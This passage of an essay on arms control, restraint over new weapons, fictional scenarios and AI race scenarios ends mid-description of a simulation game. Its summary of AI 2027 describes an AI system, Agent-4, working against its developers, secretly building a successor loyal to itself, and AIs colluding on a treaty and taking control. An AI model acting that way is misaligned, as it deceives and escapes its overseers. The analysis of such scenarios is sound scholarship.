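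A pledge not to test a hydrogen bomb would have been unusually practical to check. Nobody could be confident of having a hydrogen bomb without testing one, and monitoring tests from outside a country would have revealed few of its other secrets. The pledge would therefore have avoided most of the conflict between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A state could still have secretly done research and prepared a test, and so gained a lead of a year or more. Fermi and Rabi relied on the existing atomic stockpile to make that lead tolerable.

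Truman did not make the offer. On 31 January 1950 he announced that the United States would continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal, who opposed the decision, was at the short meeting beforehand. By the usual account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice.

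The advisers' technical doubts were well founded. Later in 1950, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others suggested that the design under discussion would not ignite. The United States had committed itself to a weapon it did not know how to make. Early in 1951, Ulam and Edward Teller thought of a different method, which most scientists expected to work.

In 1952, a State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer again proposed restraint. It suggested postponing the first full test of a thermonuclear bomb and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test such weapons. The United States went ahead with the test on 1 November, producing an explosion of about 10 megatons, some 500 times the power of the Trinity test. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, and one based on the more powerful principle used in the American test in November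 1955.

The physicist Herbert York, the first director of one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the overruled advisers had been basically right. He thought the United States could have safely waited, because it had a large lead in ordinary atomic weapons and could have responded to a Soviet test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and gone ahead.

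Both men may have been right, because York argued only that the United States could safely have waited, whether or not the Soviet Union did. Sakharov's recollection is evidence that Stalin would not have followed an American example. It is somewhat weaker evidence that he would have refused a joint test ban, which would have given him something in return. Stalin also died four months after the 1952 test, so an agreement might have involved different Soviet leaders. Since nobody proposed a joint ban, the case cannot show that the Soviet Union would have rejected one. It does show that a government may race to build a weapon despite doubts that it will work, as Truman did after apparently asking only whether the Soviet Union could build it.

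### Four agreements

In 1899, at Russia's suggestion, the International Peace Conference at The Hague adopted *Declaration (IV,1)*, in which states agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. The phrase covered aircraft nobody had yet built. The ban applied only in wars between its members, and lapsed if a non-member joined the fighting. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, had argued for the time limit. He said balloons were too inaccurate to be useful, but a better aircraft might one day strike at decisive points and shorten wars, so a permanent ban would be premature.

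This was close to what Koremenos recommends for uncertain states, a short agreement that they can reconsider once they know more. States did learn more about flight, as Count Zeppelin flew his first airship in 1900 and the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane in 1903. The ban expired on 4 September 1905, less than ten months after China ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. By the time diplomats met again in 1907, progress in flight had made the great powers more cautious about giving it up, according to the Swedish legal site lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified a new ban. It was to last until a third conference, which never met, so it is still formally in force. Italy, which had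 not joined the new ban, dropped bombs from aeroplanes in Libya in 1911.

The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has lasted since 1967, but states gave up little by accepting it. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and has to keep working for years without repair. A missile in a silo is cheaper, more accurate and always ready. The treaty did not restrict missiles or spy satellites. When the Soviet Union tested a missile that entered orbit but came down before completing one circuit, American officials accepted that this was not a breach. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied, so the treaty may yet face a harder test.

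In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons. His advisers thought the weapons were slow, depended on the weather and added little to nuclear deterrence, and they did not want to advertise a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing and keeping biological weapons but has no inspection system.

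The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly enlarged its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

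The two governments had reached opposite conclusions about the same technology, partly because scientists were learning to move genes between organisms around the time of the convention. Some Soviet biologists persuaded their leaders that this would make far more effective weapons possible. Some participants later said they had also assumed that the Americans were cheating, which nobody could disprove without inspections.

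In 1977 states signed a convention against using changes to the environment as a weapon. Between 1967 and 1972 the United States had secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia in more than 2,000 flights, hoping to turn enemy supply routes to mud. It is still unclear how much extra rain fell. People imagined much worse, including artificial earthquakes and steered hurricanes. The convention forbids hostile techniques whose effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe, and states understood "widespread" to mean an area of several hundred square kilometres. It permits research and peaceful use. Violations would be hard to prove, since a damaged country would have to show that a drought or storm was not natural. This difficulty has not mattered so far, because nobody has shown that large-scale environmental warfare works.

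### What the lasting agreements have in common

States agreed to ban orbital weapons and environmental warfare early, before armies relied on either, and did not expect to need them. Only compliance with the orbital weapons ban was easy to check.

Acting early was not enough in other cases. The balloon ban came before the aeroplane, and Fermi and Rabi proposed their pledge before the hydrogen bomb existed. Easy checking was not enough either, since governments would almost certainly have noticed aerial bombing or a ten-megaton test. Low expected military value therefore fits the record best as an explanation for restraint, but the restraint lasts only while expectations stay low. The balloon ban lost most of its support when flight improved, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological programme when genetics seemed to offer better weapons.

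This argument risks being circular if the only evidence that states expected little from a technology is that they gave it up. The evidence is better where officials recorded their opinion beforehand, as Crozier did about balloons and Nixon's advisers did about germ weapons. An agreement can also lower a technology's value by stopping the tests that would have made it useful. If Truman had offered a test ban in 1950 and Stalin had accepted, historians might now describe the hydrogen bomb as an impractical idea that neither side much wanted.

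States have sometimes limited weapons they valued highly, such as battleships between the world wars and long-range missiles in the Cold War. But they understood those weapons well by then, could count them, and usually kept a large number. None of the six cases includes a lasting agreement to give up a technology that was both poorly understood and expected to be decisive. This is weak support for the realists on the hardest kind of case, because only the atomic and hydrogen bombs clearly fit that description, and both involved the same two rivals within six years.

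### The technologies missing from the table

These six cases are not a fair sample of the technologies that states have faced. Zaidi and Dafoe chose the atomic bomb partly because people recognised its power at once and argued about it in public. The four agreements left treaties for historians to find. A project that officials doubted and stopped funding may have left only a few files, some of them still secret.

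Radiological weapons are one example. The General Advisory Committee's report on the hydrogen bomb listed producing radioactive materials for use as weapons among the reasons to build new reactors. The US Army tested such weapons in Utah around 1950 and then lost interest. In 1979 the superpowers proposed a treaty to ban them, but other states never adopted it. Hardly anyone discusses radiological weapons as a case of restraint, though the superpowers came close to mutual restraint without a treaty.

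Omitting such cases could distort the record considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that states raced for four unfamiliar technologies, made treaties about four and quietly dropped twelve. A historian who found only the first eight would conclude that half of such technologies lead to a race, when the true figure is a fifth. But the missing cases would not all count as cooperation. A government may have shown restraint if it dropped a weapon because a rival seemed uninterested, but not if it did so because the weapon didn't work. A better study would use old research budgets to identify every unfamiliar weapon that a government funded, then examine why work on each one continued or stopped. Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of 24 technologies comes closer to this, although they too had to begin with technologies important enough to be known.

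Secrecy could also bias the sample the other way, by hiding treaty breaches. The convention would look like a success despite the Soviet biological programme if no one had defected and the Soviet Union had survived. The absence of known breaches of the other treaties is reassuring mainly where a breach would be visible, as it probably would be in orbit.

### Technologies built by private companies

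Governments paid for and controlled nearly all the important work in these cases. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among the main differences between early nuclear technology and AI, which companies develop and sell around the world. In 1946, a government could have stopped its atomic programme by closing a few sites it owned. To stop a commercial technology, a government has to overrule firms, investors and customers, who may be able to resist.

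Aviation is the nearest match. Private inventors made most of the progress between the two Hague conferences and looked to armies as customers, so the technology advanced without any government deciding to race. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the interwar attempts to put aviation under international control the next best comparison after the atomic bomb. Those attempts also failed. By then, aeroplanes were useful for carrying mail and passengers, and any country with an aircraft industry could use part of it to make bombers.

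States can also bring the companies they govern into an agreement. The Outer Space Treaty makes each government responsible for what its private firms do in space and requires it to supervise them, a rule that matters far more now than it did in 1967. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit private factories, and chemical companies helped work out how to do this without exposing trade secrets. But chemical weapons had been familiar since the First World War, and the companies did not want to make them, so their ordinary business could continue almost unchanged. By contrast, a limit on the most advanced AI systems would restrict the main product that some companies are trying to build.

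## What a fictional scenario can and cannot show about states

History offers few technologies that governments barely understood but expected to be decisive. Novelists and film-makers have invented many more. An invented case can't add to the historical record, because nothing in it happened. People who study international politics use such cases anyway, for at least four purposes:

- to illustrate a theory, so that students can see it at work;
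- to draw out what a theory predicts in a case without precedent;
- to expose an assumption that a theory or policy relies on without stating it;
- to widen the range of futures that officials and scholars consider.

Of the uses of fiction, illustrating theories proves the least. The textbook chapter *When Aliens Land* applies realism, liberalism, constructivism, Marxism and feminism to *Arrival*, and all five seem to fit. A film that fits five theories gives no reason to prefer one, though it may help a student remember them. The other uses are more promising because they may produce answers the person asking did not expect.

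### One shock, several predictions

The best-known attempt to draw predictions from an impossible case is by the political scientist Daniel Drezner. Drezner, in *Theories of International Politics and Zombies*, asks how governments would respond if the dead rose and began to eat the living. Each school gives a different answer:

- Realists expect human and zombie states to end up leaving each other alone. In a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *Dan Drezner Provides the Quote of the Day* (2011), Drezner reasons that people want power, zombies want flesh, and both are scarce, so realists would see little difference between the two kinds of state.
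- Liberals expect cooperation against a common threat. Inside Higher Ed mentions his suggestion of a World Zombie Organization, which other institutions might undermine.
- Neoconservatives, who favour using military force to reshape the world, see an enemy that no agreement can satisfy. According to First Things' *The Axis of Evil Dead*, they would choose an aggressive war to keep humans dominant.
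- Constructivists think the outcome depends on how people treat the zombies. Automatic Ballpoint's *Theories of International Politics and Zombies*, an account of one of Drezner's talks, includes the idea that humans might socialise them.

Each school is applied to the same shock, so the exercise makes the schools easy to compare and shows where they agree. In an extract published by The Dish as *Toward An International Relations Theory Of Zombies* (2010), Drezner writes that most approaches expect powerful states to withstand the zombies better than poor and weak ones. A prediction shared by theories that disagree about much else probably deserves more confidence than one made by a single theory.

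The schools of international relations assume different kinds of zombies. Realists assume zombies that can run a state and respect a border, constructivists assume zombies that can learn social norms, and neoconservatives assume zombies that can do none of these things. Part of the disagreement is therefore about zombies rather than governments. A fairer comparison would first settle whether a zombie can keep a bargain. The dispute over whether one country could monopolise an alien signal has a similar problem, because much of it is about what the signal would contain.

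### Five stories about an unknown technology

Robert Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory" appeared in Astounding Science-Fiction (1941) seven months before the United States entered the Second World War. American scientists fail to make a uranium bomb but discover a radioactive dust that kills everyone where it falls. Britain uses American dust to destroy Berlin, and Germany surrenders. Colonel Manning, who runs the project, then tells the American cabinet that there is no defence against the dust, and that any modern radiation laboratory could produce a dangerous supply in about ninety days now that its staff know such a weapon is possible. He compares the situation to "a room full of men, each armed with a loaded .45".

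One cabinet secretary wants a world democracy that would control the dust. Another wants to keep the secret and leave other countries alone. A third remarks that people once expected firearms and poison gas to make war impossible. Manning argues against all three, and the president orders every country to disarm at once or face war. The Eurasian Union, which has replaced the Soviet Union, turns out to have its own dust and attacks instead of giving up its aircraft. The United States narrowly wins, after losing more than 800,000 people in Manhattan.

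An international commission then takes charge of the dust and trains pilots to guard countries other than their own. When a new American president tries to dismiss him, Manning points to the commission's bombers overhead and becomes dictator of the world. The plot depends on the assumption that attack is so easy, and defence so hopeless, that nobody can safely leave the weapon in anyone else's hands.

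Stanisław Lem's *His Master's Voice* (1968) has almost the opposite outcome. The Pentagon gathers scientists in the Nevada desert to decode a stream of neutrinos that seems to be a message from space. They make one strange substance from it. Two of them discover that the substance might transfer the force of a nuclear explosion to a distant place, allowing an untraceable attack. They test this in secret from their government and find that nobody could aim a large explosion accurately. The scientists never understand most of the message.

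Lem assumes that people can get from the message only what they already know how to look for, so it never yields the decisive prize. His plot also exposes an assumption in most theories of state behaviour, that a government knows what its scientists know. For a while, two people decide whether a superpower will learn that it might have a new weapon. Outside fiction, Szilard tried something similar in 1939 when he asked physicists not to publish.

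In Carl Sagan's *Contact* (1985), a radio message from the star Vega contains instructions for building a machine. The Earth's rotation carries Vega out of view of the American telescope that found the signal, so the Americans need foreign observatories, including Soviet ones, to record the rest of the message. Governments cooperate to read the message, then compete to build the machine. Passengers from five countries eventually travel in a machine built in Japan.

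The cooperation in Sagan's novel therefore depends on no country being able to receive the whole message by itself. This barrier is weaker than it looks. Vega never sets north of about 51 degrees latitude, so a large enough receiver in Alaska or northern Russia could follow it around the clock. The Americans need Soviet help because of where the telescopes are when the signal arrives, and a government willing to wait a few years could remove that need by building a receiver farther north.

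In *Arrival*, each of the twelve alien ships gives its hosts one-twelfth of a message, so no government can read it alone. States stop sharing anyway after a word that could mean "tool" or "weapon" alarms them. China has been communicating with the aliens through a game, and the linguist Louise Banks warns that this may teach the aliens to treat every exchange as a contest. Banks averts war because the alien language lets her see the future, where she learns what to say to a Chinese general to make him stand down, and real negotiators have no such help. Hickman and Boatright (2017), in *Stranger danger*, call the film "wildly optimistic" because its aliens are benign and humans can decode their language.

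Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008) starts from the premises that every civilisation wants above all to survive and that the universe contains a limited amount of matter. In the novel, distances are so great that civilisations cannot learn each other's intentions, and a weak one may make a sudden technological leap. The safest response to finding another civilisation is therefore to destroy it, and prudent civilisations hide.

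*Aliens, Diplomacy, and the Threat of the Dark Forest*, an article in the student journal Foreign Affairs Review, compares this reasoning with Mearsheimer's offensive realism but points out a difference. Mearsheimer thinks a great power normally cannot make a nuclear attack without suffering one in return, whereas Liu's civilisations can strike from hiding. Liu's ending shows how much depends on their ability to hide. His hero threatens to broadcast the position of the invaders' home world, which would also reveal Earth's, and the two sides reach a truce.

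The governments in these stories are about equally kind or cruel. Sagan's story and *Arrival* produce cooperation by dividing the prize into pieces, while Heinlein's and Liu's produce conflict by making attack easy and waiting dangerous. Lem's has no race because there is nothing usable to win.

### Changing one assumption

Manning tells the cabinet that if an enemy dusted American cities, surviving aircraft would poison the enemy's cities in return, and the exchange would continue until about three-quarters of mankind were dead. So he believes that both sides could retaliate, but he doesn't believe the threat of it would deter anyone from attacking first.

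Suppose that governments do hold back when they are sure of retaliation, and that everything else in the story stays the same. After Berlin, events might go like this:

1. The United States expects rivals to have dust within ninety days. Instead of issuing an ultimatum, it hides aircraft and dust in many places and tells everyone that it has done so.
2. The Eurasian Union completes its own supply. No deadline forces it to choose between disarming and attacking early, and an attack would now cost it Moscow.
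3. There is no war between them, so there is no victory that would let the United States police the world, and no commission for Manning to take over.
4. Several states end up with dust, afraid of each other but unwilling to use it.

This ending looks like the Cold War, and the altered assumption has some historical support, because the nuclear powers have not attacked each other with nuclear weapons since 1949. But that record covers only one kind of weapon and includes a few near misses.

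The dictatorship disappears, but the danger from small groups remains. In a note printed after the story, the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, stipulates that such groups can copy the weapon, so the world needs protection from "every little knot of crackpots with a mission". Retaliation will not deter a group that has no city to lose. Governments would still want strict control of laboratories and uranium, but each could now police its own territory. Rivals would share an interest in helping each other do it.

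The change also casts doubt on the narrator's claim that the ultimatum saved the United States by making the enemy attack before it was ready. The same facts are consistent with the ultimatum having caused a war that would not otherwise have happened, which would be another example of the security dilemma.

The cabinet debate also omits an option, since none of the characters suggests a treaty limited to uranium like the one Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants would propose five years later. After the war, American teams find uranium with a detector that can sense a large deposit from some distance, and such a device would have made a treaty much easier to check. Manning rejects the world democracy mainly because he considers most foreigners unfit to vote, an objection that would not apply to a team of inspectors.

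### Standards for invented cases

Scholars cannot avoid imaginary cases. Anyone who blames Bernard Baruch for the failure of atomic control implies that a better envoy might have succeeded, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Truman had sent one. Fearon (2011), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, notes that students of international relations routinely use such cases to test causal claims, although it is unclear how sound the practice is.

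Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six standards for a claim that if one thing had been different, another would have followed:

1. Specify the cause and the effect, and change one cause at a time.
2. Use connecting principles that are consistent with each other and with the change.
3. Alter as few well-established historical facts as possible.
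4. Use principles that fit well-established theory.
5. Use principles that fit well-established statistical patterns.
6. Work out what else the principles imply, and check it against the real world.

The best-known violation of the consistency standard comes from the economist Robert Fogel, who argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because someone would have invented the motor car earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that implies cars fifty years early ought to imply railways too. The same test applies to stories in which one country alone discovers a decisive weapon. If the discovery needs only ordinary physics and money, the author has to explain why a rival with both does not make it. Heinlein's story passes this test because the Eurasian Union also discovers the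 weapon.

An alien signal fails the minimal-change standard, but Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, argues that even a far-fetched change can show what causes what, and that the standard is useful mainly because we have little to compare a far-fetched case with. This seems right, and the lack of comparable cases is a drawback of using fiction. Hickman and Boatright collected encounters on Earth between people, between people and animals, and between animal species, all of which ended badly for one side. But they had no example of two unrelated intelligent species meeting, and none of contact at a distance. The statistical standard therefore gives almost no guidance about a radio message from another star.

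Tetlock and Belkin also found it "disturbing" that each school of thought could foster its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is less worried, because a map of the histories that different theories allow prepares people for more outcomes than one agreed history would. It can do this only if the schools examine each other's cases. Drezner's zombie scenario helps because one author had to apply every theory to the same event.

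### Scenarios that nobody expects to come true

Some scholars use invented futures without claiming they are likely. In *Scenario analysis and political science* (Oxford University Press, 2016), Naazneen Barma recommends scenarios that combine current trends in unexpected ways, to help people notice questions they would otherwise miss. She and her co-authors make the case at greater length in the article "Imagine a World in Which".

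Barma's main example is a 2006 workshop in Geneva, where organisers described a financial crisis that began in the United States and spread to Europe. Many of the scholars and officials present called it impossible or a waste of time. The organisers had combined trends that anyone could see, including an American housing bubble, quarrels within Europe over financial rules and a weakened International Monetary Fund. They had not predicted the crisis that followed. She suggests that a political scientist who took the scenario seriously could have begun asking how international bodies survive a crisis, or whether societies under economic stress reject refugees.

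The example shows that experts can dismiss a future too quickly. It is weaker evidence that scenarios improve research, because this one is memorable partly because it came close to the truth, and Barma does not say how many others were useless. A fair test would compare the questions asked by scholars who had worked with scenarios to those asked by similar scholars who had not.

An equivalent scenario about an unknown technology would combine facts that are already public, such as a chip shortage, a coming election and a rumour about a rival's laboratory. The aim would be to find out which questions a government could not answer if all three mattered in the same month.

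### Three objections

The Eurasian Union attacks because Heinlein decided that it would. His story is no evidence that a real government would do the same, and a hundred stories with the same ending would be no better. Whoever draws up a payoff table also chooses the numbers, but anyone can replace a 2 with a 12 and work out the new result. A novelist seldom lists his assumptions, so readers have to infer them. This is fairly easy when characters argue in a cabinet room and much harder when a general changes his mind during a telephone call.

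A subtler problem is that vivid detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. But the second group's estimate was more than three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%), presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

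If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11%, even though no single step seems doubtful. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that imagining several possible futures in detail could make experts raise their estimates until the probabilities added up to more than 100%. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn that policymakers already use fictional scenarios, including science fiction, to predict the effects of AI, and often abandon estimates of probability when they do.

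The best defence of detail in a fictional scenario is that it makes the author think. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, Finn (2025) argues that a writer who puts an invented device into a story has to ask whether it needs to be plugged in, what happens if somebody drops toast into it, and what else must be true for it to exist. Such questions can reveal consequences that are missed in an abstract argument. Heinlein, for example, noticed that a force able to police the world could also overthrow the government that created it.

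Detail therefore helps readers find a mechanism but misleads them about how likely it is. They can keep the mechanism and discard the other details. The claim that a state facing a deadline to disarm may attack first could be true in many futures without the dust, Manning or the Eurasian Union, so it is more probable than any single story in which it happens.

Plots also need conflict. Drezner says that zombie films move quickly to the apocalypse, while his theories suggest that governments would respond vigorously. A reviewer quoted by Princeton University Press jokes that constructivists should destroy the films, in case people learn to behave as selfishly as the characters. Fiction about technology has the same bias. It is common enough for a ministry to study a new weapon for three years and then cancel it, but few people would watch a film about that.

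Some authors resist this bias. Lem's scientists fail to decode most of their message, and Sagan's governments cooperate, though only after much suspicion. The direction of the bias is also known, so readers can allow for it. An organisation that commissions scenarios can go further, because it doesn't need to attract an audience, and require at least one in which the technology disappoints everybody or a dull agreement holds.

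### Telling a useful scenario from a persuasive one

*The Code War* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by a US Air Force officer, calls science fiction a "prophetic voice" on the contest between the United States and China over AI. He credits it with predicting the submarine, the atomic bomb and the police state, cites *Terminator* and *Alien* as warnings, and concludes that the two countries should cooperate. Cooperation may well be the right choice, but the films add little to the argument for it. He counts successful predictions without mentioning failures, and a reader who favored a race could cite Manning, who acts first and saves his country.

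Even fiction's apparent successes at prediction can be doubtful. Heinlein described an American atomic weapon that ends the war in about 1945, but the weapon is radioactive dust, and his scientists conclude that a uranium bomb is not even a remote possibility. He thought the dust irresistible, but the US Army later tested such a weapon and lost interest in it. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Death Dust*, the idea seems to have come from Campbell, who commissioned the story, and American officials were considering very similar weapons at about the same time.

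Stories can change political opinions, at least briefly, so it matters whether a scenario gives its readers anything to test. A useful one should meet most of these conditions:

1. Readers can identify the assumption that decides the ending, and can change it. Heinlein makes this possible by having Manning state his reasons.
2. The ending does change when the assumption does. If an author would reach the same conclusion whatever the technology was like, the story is only decoration.
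3. Every government acts for reasons that make sense from its own position. A rival that attacks because the plot needs a villain tells readers nothing about rivals.
4. The rule that connects one event to the next also fits cases outside the story. Manning's belief that retaliation deters nobody does badly on this test.
5. The author says which parts are meant to be likely and which are there to make the story readable.
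6. Someone who favours the opposite policy can write a version that follows the same rules and ends differently. The two authors can then look for the first event on which they disagree, and ask what evidence would settle it.

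## What AI scenarios and simulation games have found

Written scenarios and simulation games about AI often start from the same situation, with two governments, a few companies and a technology that might be decisive. When a president in a written scenario rejects a treaty, readers learn only that the authors found this plausible. In a game, a player who rejects one may surprise the designers. But designers still decide what players can do, how they win and how fast the technology improves, so they can also determine a game's conclusion in advance.

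### The vote in *AI 2027*

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose group is called the AI Futures Project. Unlike most scenario writers, the group aimed for accurate prediction. They wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded it and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so the plot came partly from the players.

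The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival:

1. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Its government starts merging the country's AI research into one project.
2. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, meaning the numbers that make up the trained model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks.
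3. By August the theft has helped China stay within two months of the lead. But AI systems now speed up OpenBrain's research 25 times and DeepCent's only 10 times, so the gap will probably grow.
4. China asks about arms control and gets nowhere, because American officials would rather extend their lead.
5. In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it.

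The vote is 6–4 in both endings, with the majority on different sides.

| | The committee keeps using Agent-4 | The committee slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenBrain's AI** | Agent-4 secretly builds a successor that serves Agent-4 | Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build systems they can monitor |
| **Talks in late 2027** | China offers large concessions for a pause; the United States refuses because it is winning | Diplomats discuss several kinds of deal and agree on none |
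| **2028** | Both countries arm | Both countries arm |
| **The treaty** | The two countries' AIs design it in 2029 to serve themselves | The two countries' AIs design it in 2028, with secret terms that favour the United States |
| **The result** | The AIs take control | A small American committee controls the strongest AI, and China's government falls |

The vote decides whether people keep control of AI, but it hardly affects whether states cooperate. In both endings the human negotiators fail, because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in and neither is convinced that it could catch the other cheating. The race stops only when AI systems make a bargain behind a treaty written for the public.

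The slowdown also depends on America having computing power to spare. OpenBrain loses its lead by pausing, and the government restores it by taking over other American companies' data centres, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. If China had started with as much computing power as the United States, the United States might have lost the race after the same cautious vote. The scenario therefore supports slowing down much more strongly for a leader with large reserves of computing power than for one without them.

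In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the two governments also disagree about the danger. By November, China's leader fears losing control of AI as well as losing the race, while the American president has heard that the control problem is solved. This resembles the earlier example in which one state pauses and the other races because they disagree about the risk. A warning that both governments believed might have changed the ending more than a better treaty would have.

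### How the predictions have held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), members of the group estimated that the progress they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, AI that outperforms the best human programmers would arrive around March 2028, a year later than in the story. The group's own forecasts moved later still. In an update reported in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the group expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

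These delays matter less because the group considered 2027 only the single most likely year, and its median forecasts were already later. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal made a more technical criticism. Part of the forecast assumed that each doubling in the length of task an AI can complete takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Titotal objected that such a curve reaches superhuman ability soon almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start, and that the group had little evidence for assuming one. The group later delayed its median forecast by a year and a half and corrected a graph that did not match its model.

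The grading provides little evidence about how states behave, because the scenario's predictions for 2025 were mostly about technology. One of its first major political predictions was that China would begin centralising its AI research in mid-2026. Transformer, reporting on Chinese policy that year, found no such project. A secret one is possible, but so far the scenario's forecasts about AI seem to have been more accurate than those about China.

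Another problem is that both endings share the same first two and a half years, including the theft and the failed approach to American diplomats. A reader who doubts either event has no alternative version to read. CFG, a European think tank, instead wrote several scenarios, each with more than one ending, to show how the results change with assumptions about the speed of progress and who holds power. This makes each story less persuasive, which is probably an advantage.

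### An agreement that lasts until 2040

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a much more hopeful story. It sets out "Plan A", which is what the group thinks governments should do, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and national security, calls this method "scenario scrutiny", in which a policy's proponents test it by writing out in detail how it might work.

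In the story, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, after an American election dominated by AI. From 2030 to 2035 they let AI systems become about as capable as top human experts, but no more. They then pause until 2040 while researchers work on safety. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's description of "multiple companies across multiple countries" continuing to develop AI slowly. That makes the agreement closer to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing than to a ban. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, calls it basically an arms control deal that lets research on controlling AI continue.

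Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the project, calls a joint system of AI regulation the plan's linchpin. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads it as a treaty about computing power that would replace companies' voluntary promises. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies would also have to be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. Publishing the research would show what a company is trying to build without giving everyone the finished system, as publishing the weights would.

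The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, compared ways to verify such a deal in its slowdown ending. Spies and satellites might miss a hidden project. Inspectors could easily confirm that chips were switched off, but a shutdown would be very expensive. Tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips could report how the chips were being used, so permitted work could continue. Each side would probably still hide some chips, but a secret site with 5% of the original computing power could do research only about 5% as fast.

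That figure is reassuring for a year or two, but an agreement lasting more than ten years has to meet harder conditions:

- **Dangerous AI has to go on needing more chips than anyone can hide.** If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given system every year, a hidden 5% could do after about four years and four months what the whole stock could do at the start. The agreement would therefore have to slow the discovery of better methods, or lower the limit on hidden chips as they improved.
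- **Openness must not help cheats too much.** A secret laboratory could use everything that honest companies published, while publishing nothing itself.
- **Governments have to tolerate the inspections.** Coe and Vaynman found that inspection fails when it exposes too much else. Plan A deals with part of this problem by making most AI research public anyway, but a data centre may also hold military secrets.
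- **The deal has to survive changes of government.** The United States will hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and a new president might think the danger exaggerated or the terms unfair.
- **The governments have to act in time.** In the story they sign about a year before superintelligence would have arrived, so a forecast that was wrong by a year could make the agreement useless.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The paper acknowledges that this would give up America's technological lead, might leak sensitive information through verification, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that a race would be worse. Plan A would allow AI development to continue, which might make it easier for companies to accept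 but harder to verify, since inspectors would have to distinguish permitted progress from forbidden progress. An interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) presents the rule as a ban on runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly design better successors. It is not obvious when ordinary use of AI in research becomes one.

The same people have therefore written one story in which diplomacy fails and another in which it succeeds. The second differs in assuming that governments are willing to act early. *AI 2040* helps show what an agreement would need and where it might break, but it provides no evidence that governments will want one.

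### Forty-three games of *Intelligence Rising*

In a game, the players rather than a writer decide whether to cooperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though conference games had up to 60. The players included students, academics, insurers, and staff of think tanks and AI companies, and at least 39 games had someone with expert knowledge of AI or its governance.

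Four teams play the United States, China, and usually one large technology company from each country. The rules work roughly as follows:

1. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides what AI research to fund. It can do either in secret.
2. All the teams commit themselves before seeing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice.
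3. Research leads towards "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.
4. A team that deploys such a system rolls for safety. If several deploy, each rolls separately, and any failure is bad for everyone.

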